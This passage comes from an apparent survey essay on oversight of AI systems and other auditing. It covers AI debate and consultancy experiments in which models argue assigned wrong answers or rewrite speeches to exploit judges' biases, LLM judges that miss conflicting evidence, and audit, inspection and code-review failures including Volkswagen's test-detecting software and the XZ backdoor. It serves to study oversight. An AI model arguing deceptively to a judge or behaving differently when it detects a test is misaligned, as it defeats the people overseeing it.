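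The critic's opening statement produced nearly all the benefit. In the successful pairs, removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. Kenton's team had also found no significant benefit from three rounds of debate over one, and Khan's team found none for AI judges. Rounds matter a great deal in a debate by halving, but in these experiments the two sides don't have to narrow their disagreement, and the judge has to weigh the whole exchange.

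### Consultants who have to defend a wrong answer

In Michael's and Khan's consultancy experiments, the judge was at an unusual disadvantage because the consultant had the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict 90% of the time when her consultant is right and 60% of the time when he is wrong. She is right 75% of the time if half of all consultants are wrong, and 86% of the time if only 12% are wrong, even though her skill at judging is the same.

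Michael and colleagues chose the even split as a worst case. Trainers often reward AI systems for answers that people approve of, and if people can't tell true answers from false ones, a system may learn merely to sound truthful. With an even split, the judge also can't guess the answer from the adviser's position.

To estimate the effect of a more realistic arrangement, Kenton and colleagues kept only the consultancies in which the model defended the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text. They selected debates in a similar way, with the model defending its own answer against an opponent. On the hidden-text questions, the judge was now more accurate after consultancy than after debate.

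That doesn't show that consultancy is better, because a judge who always agreed with this consultant would be right 88% of the time and would never catch a mistake. When the model's own answer was wrong, judges were much more likely to reject it after a debate than after consultancy, but they also rejected more right answers. Which procedure is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. For training, Kenton and colleagues care most about catching wrong answers, since approving them could reinforce the model's mistakes.

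Assigning the consultant an answer can also make consultancy look better than it is. Language models trained to be honest are often poor liars, and Khan and colleagues found that theirs sometimes conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. In Michael's experiment, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Judges could recognize a badly told lie, but an honest consultant had no similar way to remove their doubts.

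### Knowledge that nobody can quote

As Shah and colleagues pointed out, these experiments are limited because hiding a story from the judge doesn't make her reason any worse. If a future AI reasons better than its judge, she may be unable to follow its argument even with a better quotation.

Kenton and colleagues saw a small example of this in their logic puzzles, where the judge had all the premises. They reread 12 debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly and found that the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's case, but the judge didn't use it.

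People may be better judges of debates than the language models often used in their place. Human judges were right 88% of the time in Khan's debates, compared with 76% for a language model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Its judges said which of two statements they believed, and how confidently, before they saw any arguments.

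The quotation tool is another simplification, because an expert's knowledge may not be written down anywhere a judge would trust. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people supervising a far more capable AI could count on such a tool. Khan and colleagues note that without one, an adviser could invent a different version of the story to fit the wrong answer, and the judge would have no way to tell.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) applies the design to real-world claims, about which judges may already have opinions. An adviser must argue that a claim is true or false and give the web address of the source for each piece of evidence it highlights. A judge who can open the page can read the sentences around the quotation.

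## Whether judges allow for what they are not shown

A judge who sees only the quotations an adviser picked should ask what the adviser left out. Unravelling, for example, happens only if buyers assume the worst about a seller who withholds his report. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people reason this way, and recent studies have examined how language models judge partial or mixed evidence.

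### People who know they have heard one side

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students short accounts of six court cases. In one, a union representative sued a chain of drugstores for false arrest after a manager called the police on him for insisting on talking to staff on the shop floor. Some students read the background and both sides' arguments, then voted for one side. The others read the background with one side's arguments or none, and predicted how many of 20 voters had favoured the plaintiff.

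Students were told repeatedly that the voters had read both sides and that the other students had been randomly assigned a side to read. The arguments added no facts to the background, and the missing arguments were easy to guess. Students still leaned towards the side they had read. On average, they predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading only the plaintiff's arguments, 9.5 after reading only the defendant's, and 11.3 after reading both. When another 203 students watched videos of actors delivering longer closing speeches, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from 2.8 votes to nearly 5.

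The gap was largest when both sides had strong arguments, which is also when a judge most needs to hear both.

Students who had read one side were also more confident. When asked for a range that would contain the true number of votes 90% of the time, they gave ranges averaging 10.4 votes, compared with 11.1 for those who had read both sides, although their predictions were no more accurate. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people take consistency as a reason for confidence, and arguments from one side are more consistent than arguments from both.

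### Silence and missing numbers

In the court cases, nobody with a stake in the verdict decided what to withhold. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) studied silence chosen by an interested party. In its laboratory game, a sender could disclose or withhold private information, and a receiver then had to act.

Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders stayed silent, at least without repeated feedback, so senders had good reason to withhold bad news.

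Suppose the information is a whole-number score from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and senders hide every 1 and 2. A receiver who hears nothing should guess 1.5. If she guesses 2.5 instead, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it, so unravelling stops there.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) studied people who had to estimate an average from a selected part of the data. A substantial share averaged only the numbers they saw. Many apparently didn't think of the missing numbers, and the mistake was more common when the problem required harder calculations.

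Correcting for missing evidence can be simple for someone who thinks to do it. Suppose six numbers are drawn at random between 0 and 100, and a source reports only those above 50. It reports three, which average 75. The three missing numbers must be 50 or below, so they should average about 25, and the best estimate for the average of all six is 50.

### Language models that can see both sides

A judge can also fail to use evidence that nobody has hidden. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had language models check claims against evidence that human annotators had gathered. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods.

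The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient or was conflicting. The dataset labels the mask claim as conflicting, but a panel of three models called it refuted, with an average confidence of 96%. Four newer models, tested individually, gave one-sided verdicts on 21% to 48% of the 150 claims labelled as conflicting. They did so even though the instructions described the "conflicting" verdict in detail, gave three examples of it and told them not to reduce a mixed case to a refutation.

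The models had sometimes noticed the conflict. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked each one whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required a quotation for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. When a one-sided verdict agreed with the dataset, the two models reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time. The other two models often missed conflicts they had reported earlier, so this test can't show what they had noticed.

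In another version, each model listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave a verdict with its list in view. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave 27 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 had done so for 23 of its 33 one-sided verdicts, and the other two models for fewer than half of theirs (27 of 58 and 13 of 37).

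The models also chose a side on 9% to 29% of the 35 claims that the dataset labels as having insufficient evidence.

These percentages measure disagreement with the dataset, which may be wrong. When two people relabelled 20 of the claims, one marked three as conflicting and the other marked two, with none in common. Many readers would call the mask claim false despite the qualification. A model may also be right to accept a claim after listing two items against it, since some evidence deserves little weight. But the lists show that a model can find opposing evidence without reflecting it in its verdict.

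### When a tenth of the source is enough

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much of a source a language model needs to see to check an answer. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information to determine the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

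A better judge didn't make up for a missing source. On 1,100 claims, three models whose prices differed more than tenfold scored 57% to 59% without the source document and 78% to 80% with it. Guessing would score 50%.

Judges without the source were usually too suspicious. In a test on AI-written answers, they marked 73% to 80% of the text of correct answers as wrong, and a judge that objects to nearly everything can't tell good answers from bad ones. Theory recommends scepticism when an interested party withholds evidence, but no interested party had withheld the source in this test.

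The judge did almost as well with a small part of the source, though. For 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues showed it only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the errors that human annotators had marked, compared with 92.7% with the full source. It also raised slightly more false alarms, 3.73 per correct answer instead of 3.36, and so missed the target the team had set in advance. When the judge saw everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled.

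This is compatible with Xu's results, because in both studies the amount of evidence shown matters less than whether the evidence on both sides affects the verdict. A search for the sentences nearest to a claim can return sentences that contradict it as well as ones that support it. For the claim about the second floor, the search should find the sentence giving the price range. An adviser defending the assistant's reply would leave that sentence out and perhaps quote one about how much prices vary. Either selection could contain three genuine sentences, and Perez and colleagues' programs misled readers with one.

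Kumar and colleagues didn't test sentences picked to mislead the judge. Choosing sentences by relevance can also mislead the judge without any dishonesty, if the decisive passage doesn't resemble the claim. In the lighthouse story, a search for sentences close to "the keeper let the lamp go out" would probably return the keeper's false confession and might miss the sentence about his sleeping daughter.

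In another of their tests, genuine evidence misled the judge even though nobody had chosen it to persuade. The judge was checking sentences from summaries of news articles, and it was 77% accurate when given the article. When the team added a correct summary written by a person, accuracy fell to 62%, and the share of correct sentences that the judge marked as wrong rose from 31% to 70%. They believe the judge rejected true sentences because the human summary didn't mention them. If so, it took omission as evidence that a sentence was false, even though any summary leaves out most of the article. But on questions with a single right answer, showing the judge that answer improved its accuracy.

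False alarms do further harm if someone acts on them. In one test, AI systems revised their answers after reading complaints from a judge that could see the answers but not the instructions for writing them. The answers had met 84% of their requirements before the revision and met 70% after it. When the systems were told to revise without any complaints to read, the share rose to 87%.

### Debates that exploit the judge's biases

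In a debate, each side can supply what the other leaves out, but the judge still has to give it the right weight. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) with 369 people, each of whom read one AI-written debate about a detective story. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Participants couldn't read the story, and each debater opened with facts that favoured its own side.

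In most of the debates, a language model had rewritten one side's later speeches to exploit a bias, by making them longer, adding jargon, using fallacies or repeatedly returning to the opening facts. 67% of participants sided with the debater who spoke first when that debater's speeches had been rewritten, compared with 50% when the opponent's had been. Liu and colleagues report this as an average shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own.

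The experimenters kept only rewrites that had changed at least one language model's verdict, so ordinary jargon or padding may have less effect. The comparison with unaltered debates is also less clear. In those debates, 71% of 72 participants sided with the first speaker, so rewriting that speaker's speeches brought no visible gain.

Afterwards, 242 participants explained their verdicts. The 56 who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. But 53 of those 56 had read one of the two easiest stories. In the story about a missing quarterback, those who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. In the story about a stolen necklace, they were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the rest. Heel marks in the carpet were a useful clue in the necklace story, but many of the people who didn't rely on physical evidence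 were distracted by a colonel's large pockets.

Relying on physical evidence didn't protect people from the manipulation. In debates with rewritten speeches, 69% of those who relied on physical evidence sided with the manipulated debater, compared with 62% of everyone who gave an explanation.

Recognising the manipulation helped people resist it but didn't make them more accurate. The 88 participants who correctly said which side was biased chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. Both groups identified the real culprit in just over half of cases. The biased side accused the real culprit in half of the debates, so distrusting it didn't help people find the culprit.

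Participants were also right more often when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first (63% of the time, compared with 41% otherwise). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the debater accusing the culprit may have spoken first in the easier stories.

### What helps

The court cases show that telling people their evidence is one-sided isn't enough to make them allow for what they haven't seen. Every student received that warning, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it helped at all.

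Asking people about the missing side worked much better. In a further experiment with 149 students, Brenner and colleagues asked half the students, before they made a prediction, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Answering this question cut the gap between the two one-sided groups from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students rated the unseen arguments as only slightly weaker, so the original error came more from not thinking about the other side than from underrating it. Enke's participants seem to have made a similar mistake.

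Xu compared three sets of instructions for language models. The shortest only named and briefly defined the four verdicts. The table gives the share of conflicting claims on which each model chose a side.

| Model | Brief definitions | Detailed instructions | Detailed instructions, evidence listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63% | 29% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 30% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63% | 48% | 39% |
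| Mistral Small 4 | 59% | 21% | 25% |

Detailed instructions helped every model, but Xu gives contradictory accounts of whether they also led to more false reports of conflict. Listing the evidence first helped three of the four models. With this change, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence, but wrongly reported a conflict on 11 more of the 100 claims with one-sided evidence.

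Extra steps don't always help. When Kumar and colleagues had a judge restate the source before checking a summary, the judge's accuracy fell from 70% to 67%. When they numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for every complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer, and the share of errors it found dropped by only half a percentage point.

Letting the judge decline to take a side had the largest effect, just as Arthur needed the answer "Don't know!" to resist Morgana. Xu's panel of three models gave one-sided verdicts on 89% of conflicting claims when "conflicting" wasn't an option and on 19% when it was. But adding the option also lowered the panel's accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 95% to 78%. In nearly half of the remaining one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, one model had voted "conflicting" and the other two had outvoted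 it. If one such vote had been enough to block a one-sided verdict, the 19% rate would have fallen to 10%, but accuracy on the other claims would have fallen to 67%.

Judges can also learn from experience. The receivers that Jin and colleagues studied became sceptical enough about silence only after repeated feedback, and training on selected cells made the image judges harder to mislead. Outside the laboratory, though, a judge may never find out what a silent party was hiding. A judge that has learned how one selector behaves could still misread another with different aims.

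## Audit samples and inspections

Financial auditors often judge a huge set of records from a few dozen of them, and the company that keeps the records usually cares what they find. Professional standards cover how to choose the records and what to do about errors. For public companies in the United States, the standard is *AS 2315*, issued by the PCAOB, the board that oversees those companies' auditors. Many other countries use versions of an international standard, ISA 530. Ireland's regulator, IAASA, publishes its version as *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), and the UK's regulator, the FRC, publishes *ISA (UK) 530* (2025).

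### Choosing what to check

Before sampling an account, auditors set a *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error the account could contain without making the company's financial statements seriously wrong. When they test a routine, such as a manager's approval of every payment, they set a *tolerable rate* of failures instead. The PCAOB considers 5% or less reasonable for an auditor who has no other evidence that the routine works, and 10% or more for one who has such evidence.

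With random selection, a computer draws items from the complete list. An auditor can also take every 50th item after a random start, as long as the records have no pattern that repeats at the same interval. In *monetary-unit sampling*, she draws individual dollars from the account's total and examines the invoice each one belongs to. A $20,000 invoice is then 100 times as likely to be selected as a $200 one, which helps if she is looking for inflated amounts.

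Auditors also use their own judgement. They check every item large enough that an error in it could by itself exceed the tolerable misstatement, and sample only from the rest. Both PCAOB and IAASA allow *haphazard* selection, in which the auditor follows no system but tries not to favour any items, for instance by not skipping documents that are hard to find. IAASA rules this out for statistical sampling, which requires every item to have a known chance of selection. Haphazard choices may also be easier to predict than random ones, because a company may learn over the years that its auditor never checks files kept in the basement, for example.

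### What a clean sample supports

Suppose an auditor tests whether managers approved a company's payments and will tolerate a failure rate of up to 5%. If managers failed to approve exactly 5% of payments, a random sample of *n* payments would contain no failures with probability 0.95^*n*, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 59. In PCAOB's example, the auditor finds no failures in 60 items and may conclude that the approval routine works well enough. One failure in 60 would be much weaker evidence, because a routine that fails 5% of the time would produce at most one failure in 19% of such samples. It would produce at most two in 42% of them, and PCAOB says an auditor who finds two may consider the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% unacceptable.

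The same calculation works for money. If an account totals $1 million and invented invoices make up $50,000 of it, each randomly drawn dollar has a 5% chance of coming from one, so the auditor again needs 59 draws. To detect the same $50,000 in a $10 million account, she needs 598 draws.

A clean sample doesn't show that there are no errors. If managers had failed to approve 2% of the payments, a sample of 60 would still be clean 30% of the time. A sample of recorded items also can't reveal what the company left out of its books. The PCAOB suggests looking for unrecorded sales by sampling shipping documents, and for unrecorded debts by sampling payments the company made later. An auditor may also fail to notice that a document is false, and this risk would remain even if she read every document. Her checks differ in this way from the queries in the mathematical results, which always return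 the truth.

The standards also set rules for when a check fails. In one of PCAOB's examples, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds that the 50 items overstate the company's assets by $3,000 in total. She has to assume that the other items are similar, which gives an estimated overstatement of $60,000. Under the British standard, she may treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare" circumstances and after extra work. If she can't check an item, perhaps because the company has lost the paperwork, and no other test is suitable, FRC requires her to count it as an error. This rule applies the sceptical reading, so a company can't improve its results by losing documents.

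### Tanks of water and a borrowed building

In the early 1960s, Anthony De Angelis's company borrowed heavily against the vegetable oil in its storage tanks in Bayonne, New Jersey. A subsidiary of American Express inspected the tanks and issued receipts for the oil, which lenders accepted as security. The inspectors took measurements through hatches in the top and found oil, but many of the tanks held mostly water with oil floating on it. Some had a separate oil-filled compartment under the hatch, so that even a sample from the bottom would be oil. Pipes connected the tanks, and the company could pump the same oil from one to the next as the inspectors moved along. When the fraud collapsed in November 1963, the losses were roughly $150 million.

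The inspectors needed to stop the company from moving oil between tanks during the inspection, either by sealing the valves first or by measuring all the tanks at the same time. Choosing tanks at random wouldn't have been enough while the company could still refill them. The inspectors also needed to sample the tanks at points away from the hatches.

ZZZZ Best, a California carpet-cleaning company, reported in the mid-1980s that most of its revenue came from restoring buildings after fires and floods, but it had made up the restoration business. When an auditor asked to see a large job in Sacramento, associates of the founder, Barry Minkow, talked their way into an office building there, put up company signs and showed the auditor around on a weekend. The audit firm had agreed in writing not to contact the building's owner, the insurers or the contractors.

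This audit lacked independent access. The auditor had insisted on seeing a real site, but everything he learned there came through the company. Even if he had chosen the site at random, the company might have shown him a different borrowed building if it had time to prepare one. A phone call to the building's owner could have exposed the fraud.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleaner in official laboratory tests than on the road. The software recognised a test from data such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed, and then ran the emission controls fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen installed the software in about 11 million cars before US regulators made the deception public in 2015.

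The laboratory measurements were accurate, but the test conditions were predictable, so regulators could have picked the cars at random and still not caught Volkswagen. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by fitting portable instruments to two Volkswagens and driving them on ordinary roads.

### How often to inspect

Suppose a firm gains *g* by cheating. If an inspector catches it, the firm has to give up the gain and pay a penalty *F*. If she inspects with probability *p* and always recognises cheating, the firm's average profit from cheating is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*. Cheating loses money when

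*p* > *g*/(*g* + *F*).

With a gain of £10,000 and a penalty of £40,000, the inspector has to inspect more than 20% of the time.

In the basic *inspection game*, the firm and the inspector choose at the same time, and neither can make a binding promise. Suppose an inspection costs £500 and catching a cheat prevents £10,000 of harm. If firms never cheated, the inspector would stop inspecting to save money, and firms would start to cheat. If they always cheated, she would always inspect, and they would stop. The only stable outcome is that she inspects 20% of the time and firms cheat 5% of the time. With 5% cheating, an inspection prevents £500 of harm on average, which equals its cost.

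If the penalty *F* rises to £90,000, the inspector can inspect half as often, but firms still cheat 5% of the time, because that rate depends only on her costs and benefits. She does better if she can commit to an inspection rate in advance. If firms believe she will inspect slightly more than 20% of the time whatever happens, none of them gains by cheating.

Inspectors also sometimes miss cheating. If an inspection catches a cheat with probability *d*, the condition becomes *p* > *g*/(*d*(*g* + *F*)). With the original penalty and *d* at 50%, the inspector has to inspect more than 40% of the time. If *d* is below 20%, the firm profits from cheating even when it knows she will inspect.

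### Certain audits on Java

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in Indonesia that came close to testing that last case. It covered 608 villages on Java, each about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of these projects. Before construction began, 283 of the villages learned that auditors would definitely visit their project and read out the findings at a public meeting. Olken assigned the audits at random by subdistrict, because officials who heard about audits in a neighbouring village might have expected one too.

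Olken measured the theft separately from the audits. After construction, engineers arrived without notice and dug ten holes at random places in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. The survey team also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what the village said it had spent. He also had four short test roads built to find out how much material disappears during honest construction.

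In villages without the guaranteed audits, 27.7% of the spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages with them. Other analyses of the data gave reductions of between 5 and 9 percentage points, and Olken settles on about 8.

Some of the misconduct may have moved to where the auditors weren't looking. They checked the accounts and the road but not who had worked on it. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. These are large differences, since only about 30% of households had such work. Officials' relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid jobs, and Olken leans towards the view that officials substituted nepotism for theft. He doesn't consider the evidence conclusive, though, and officials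 facing an audit might have hired relatives because they trusted them to do a good job.

He also sent hundreds of villagers invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up about three quarters of the cost. Workers had a personal reason to defend their pay, but less reason to object to a thinner layer of gravel, which hurt everyone only a little.

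Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing in the audited villages, where the probability of inspection (*p* in the inspection game) was 1. The auditors reported problems in 90% of these villages, but most problems were procedural, such as incomplete receipts, and the findings seldom proved theft. Prosecutions were rare, so for many officials the main penalty was public disgrace. Olken estimates that guaranteed audits reduced missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years.

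### Auditors paid by the plants they check

Unlike the inspector in the game, a real inspector may have reasons not to report what she finds. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year, and they normally choose and pay the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

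For two years, the researchers changed the system for about half of 473 plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings during unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

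Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air from their boilers. When the colleges rechecked the plants, 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit:

| System | Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | Rechecks just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
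| Random assignment, central pay and rechecks | 39% | 14% |

Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, because writing down a number just under the pollution limit was cheaper than taking a measurement.

Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mainly because the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their pollution.

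Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Only the rechecks were a surprise. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its filters or run its boiler less hard for the day.

### Election audits with a stated risk

Colorado's election audits are *risk-limiting audits*. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) explains that in these audits, people inspect some of the paper ballots by hand to check that the machines reported the real winners. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. Stark (2023) also requires that the audit never overturn a correct result.

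Officials first prepare a *ballot manifest*, which IFES's *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021) defines as a log of where and how they have stored the ballots. They roll dice for the *seed*, the random number that determines which ballots to inspect, only after the manifest is ready. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) explains that someone who knew the seed before the ballots were in their final order might be able to arrange for the sample to support a false result. After the draw, anyone can use the seed to verify that officials inspected the right ballots. *SOBA* (2011) adds that officials should choose the seed only once. Otherwise they could keep rolling until they got a convenient sample.

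Suppose a million people vote in a race between two candidates, and the machines report that one of them won by 20,000 votes, a margin of 2%. The voting system has already committed to a record of each ballot. If she didn't win, the records must exaggerate her lead by at least 20,000 votes. One false record can add at most two votes to her lead, by turning a vote for her rival into a vote for her, so at least 10,000 records, or 1%, must be false. The chance that *n* random ballots all match their records is then at most 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. If auditors inspect 299 random ballots and all match, they can confirm the result with a risk limit of 5%. In practice they start with slightly more, so that a few harmless discrepancies don't force a much larger count.

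When a voting system doesn't produce a record that auditors can match to each ballot, they can inspect random ballots and check whether the reported winner is far enough ahead in the sample. With a 2% margin, a standard method of this kind needs about 15,000 ballots on average when the reported result is correct. According to *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of ballots needed for this kind of audit, but roughly doubles it when auditors can compare ballots with individual records. With a 1% margin, they would need about 60,000 ballots without such records and 600 with them.

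If a voting system commits only to a total for each batch, auditors have to count the whole batch to check that total. Stark's method uses the batch totals to construct a substitute record for each ballot, so auditors can draw ballots one at a time. He estimates that, if the reported results were accurate, auditors could have checked California's 2020 presidential result at a 5% risk limit with about 70 ballots, compared with about 26,700 when counting whole batches. In 2022, Georgia officials counted more than 231,000 ballot cards for an audit that Stark calculates could have used about 1,300.

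All these guarantees depend on an accurate manifest. According to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026), errors in the listed batch sizes can invalidate the risk limit once they are about as large as the margin. In the example, listing batches as 2% larger or smaller than they are could be enough. Preparing an accurate manifest can therefore take more work than inspecting the sample.

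The paper ballots also have to be the ones people cast. If someone replaced some of them in storage before officials prepared the manifest, even a full hand count could confirm the wrong winner. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* therefore recommends a separate *compliance audit* to check whether the paper trail is accurate enough to rely on.

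## Code review of diffs

Unlike auditors, who sample from completed accounts, programmers check software one change at a time while they are still writing it. On many projects, a second programmer must approve code before anyone can add it. That reviewer usually reads a *diff*, a list of the lines that the change adds and removes. She can read every changed line rather than a sample, but those lines may be a tiny part of the program, and the author picked them by deciding what to change.

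### A correct change that breaks another file

Suppose a library has a program that writes reminder letters, and a programmer wants each letter to list the overdue books by title instead of by date. In the diff, a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added one. The other lines are unchanged and help the reviewer find her place.

```
  def overdue_books(member):
      late = [book for book in member.loans if book.due < today()]
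-     return sorted(late, key=due_date)
+     return sorted(late, key=title)
```

The new line does exactly what the programmer intended. But the library also charges 10p a day for whichever book is most overdue, and another file works out the fine:

```
  oldest = overdue_books(member)[0]
  fine = 0.10 * days_late(oldest)
```

This file depends on the first book on the list being the oldest loan, which was true until the change. A member who is 30 days late with *Ulysses* and two days late with *Emma* used to owe £3.00 and now owes 20p. Nobody edited the second file, so it doesn't appear in the diff. The reviewer would not find the problem by studying the changed line, but she would find it quickly by searching the program for other uses of `overdue_books`.

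### What else a diff leaves out

Most programs rely on *dependencies*, packages of code that other people maintain. Updating one may bring in thousands of lines that the reviewer never sees, because the diff shows only one changed line, the version number. The reviewer also may not see what happens during the *build*, the process that turns source code into the program people run. Review tools generally can't display binary files in a readable form, and some collapse automatically generated files.

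A diff also leaves out earlier changes, and two changes can be harmless separately but not together. For example, one month a programmer lets library staff save a letter before they have filled in the address. The next month, another programmer makes the system post all saved letters at midnight. Each diff looks fine, but together the changes cause the library to post letters with no address.

A programmer who submits a change has less control over the evidence than the keeper who chose which 100 records to show. Software computes the diff, so the programmer can't leave out a changed line. But he decides whether to submit one large change or ten small ones, and he writes the description. If he writes "Sort reminder letters by title", the reviewer will probably check the letters and may never think of fines. Being sceptical about what was left out doesn't help her much here, because every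 diff, honest or not, leaves out nearly all of the program.

### How many defects reviewers find

Reviewers miss a lot even when they can read all the code. In 2013 Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. Nobody found all seven, and on average they found 2.33. If each reviewer independently had a one in three chance of spotting a particular flaw, the chance that eight reviewers would all miss it would be about 4%. Reviewers tend to overlook the same things, so the real chance may be higher.

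What reviewers think they are looking for strongly affects what they find. In a 2022 experiment by Larissa Braz and colleagues, 150 participants reviewed code that contained a vulnerability. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find it. Also giving them a security checklist did not significantly improve the result further.

The size of a change also affects how well people review it. In 2019, Tobias Baum, Kurt Schneider and Alberto Bacchelli had 50 participants, mostly professional developers, review one small change and two larger ones. The participants were significantly more effective on the small one. Their working memory was moderately associated with finding defects that require combining information from different places, like the fault in the library's program, but was almost unrelated to finding other defects.

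This seems to favour splitting large changes into small ones, and many companies keep changes small. A 2018 study by Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues found that the median change at Google was 24 lines. But in a 2019 experiment by Marco di Biase and colleagues with 28 developers, those who reviewed split changes found no more defects than the others, though they reported fewer false positives and looked at more of the surrounding code.

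Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and this order can affect what reviewers find even though nobody chose it to influence the verdict. In a 2022 study, Enrico Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 proposed changes to Java projects and found that files near the top of the list received more comments. They then planted two defects in two files and switched the order of the files for half of their 106 participants. Position made no difference to whether participants found one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of reviewers would find that defect when its file came first, about 26% would find it when its file came last.

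There is less evidence about descriptions. SmartBear, which sells code review software, studied about 2,500 reviews at Cisco and reported in 2006 that reviewers found far fewer defects when authors had annotated their changes beforehand. The authors may have noticed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to overlook the mistakes. After checking a sample of 300 reviews, SmartBear concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes. But the authors chose whether to write notes, so careful authors may have written more of them.

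Notes from a language model do steer reviewers. In a study published in 2025, Rosalia Tufano and colleagues asked 29 experts to review programs, and some of the experts started from an AI-generated review. Those experts concentrated on the places the AI had pointed out rather than searching elsewhere. They reported more minor problems than experts working unaided, but not a larger number of serious ones, and they saved no time.

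Language models can also be better than people at finding defects. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise AI-written code, and the models caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review it. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many bugs as a model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

Reviewers now regularly receive code written by AI agents. Microsoft gave an AI coding agent tasks in the core code of .NET, its software platform, and the agent proposed 878 changes in ten months. The team merged 535 of them, which added over 95,000 lines, an average of roughly 180 per change. A person can still read a change of that size, but a merged change may contain defects that nobody noticed.

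### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis that found nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages using it. In early 2024, a trusted contributor added a backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many Linux servers.

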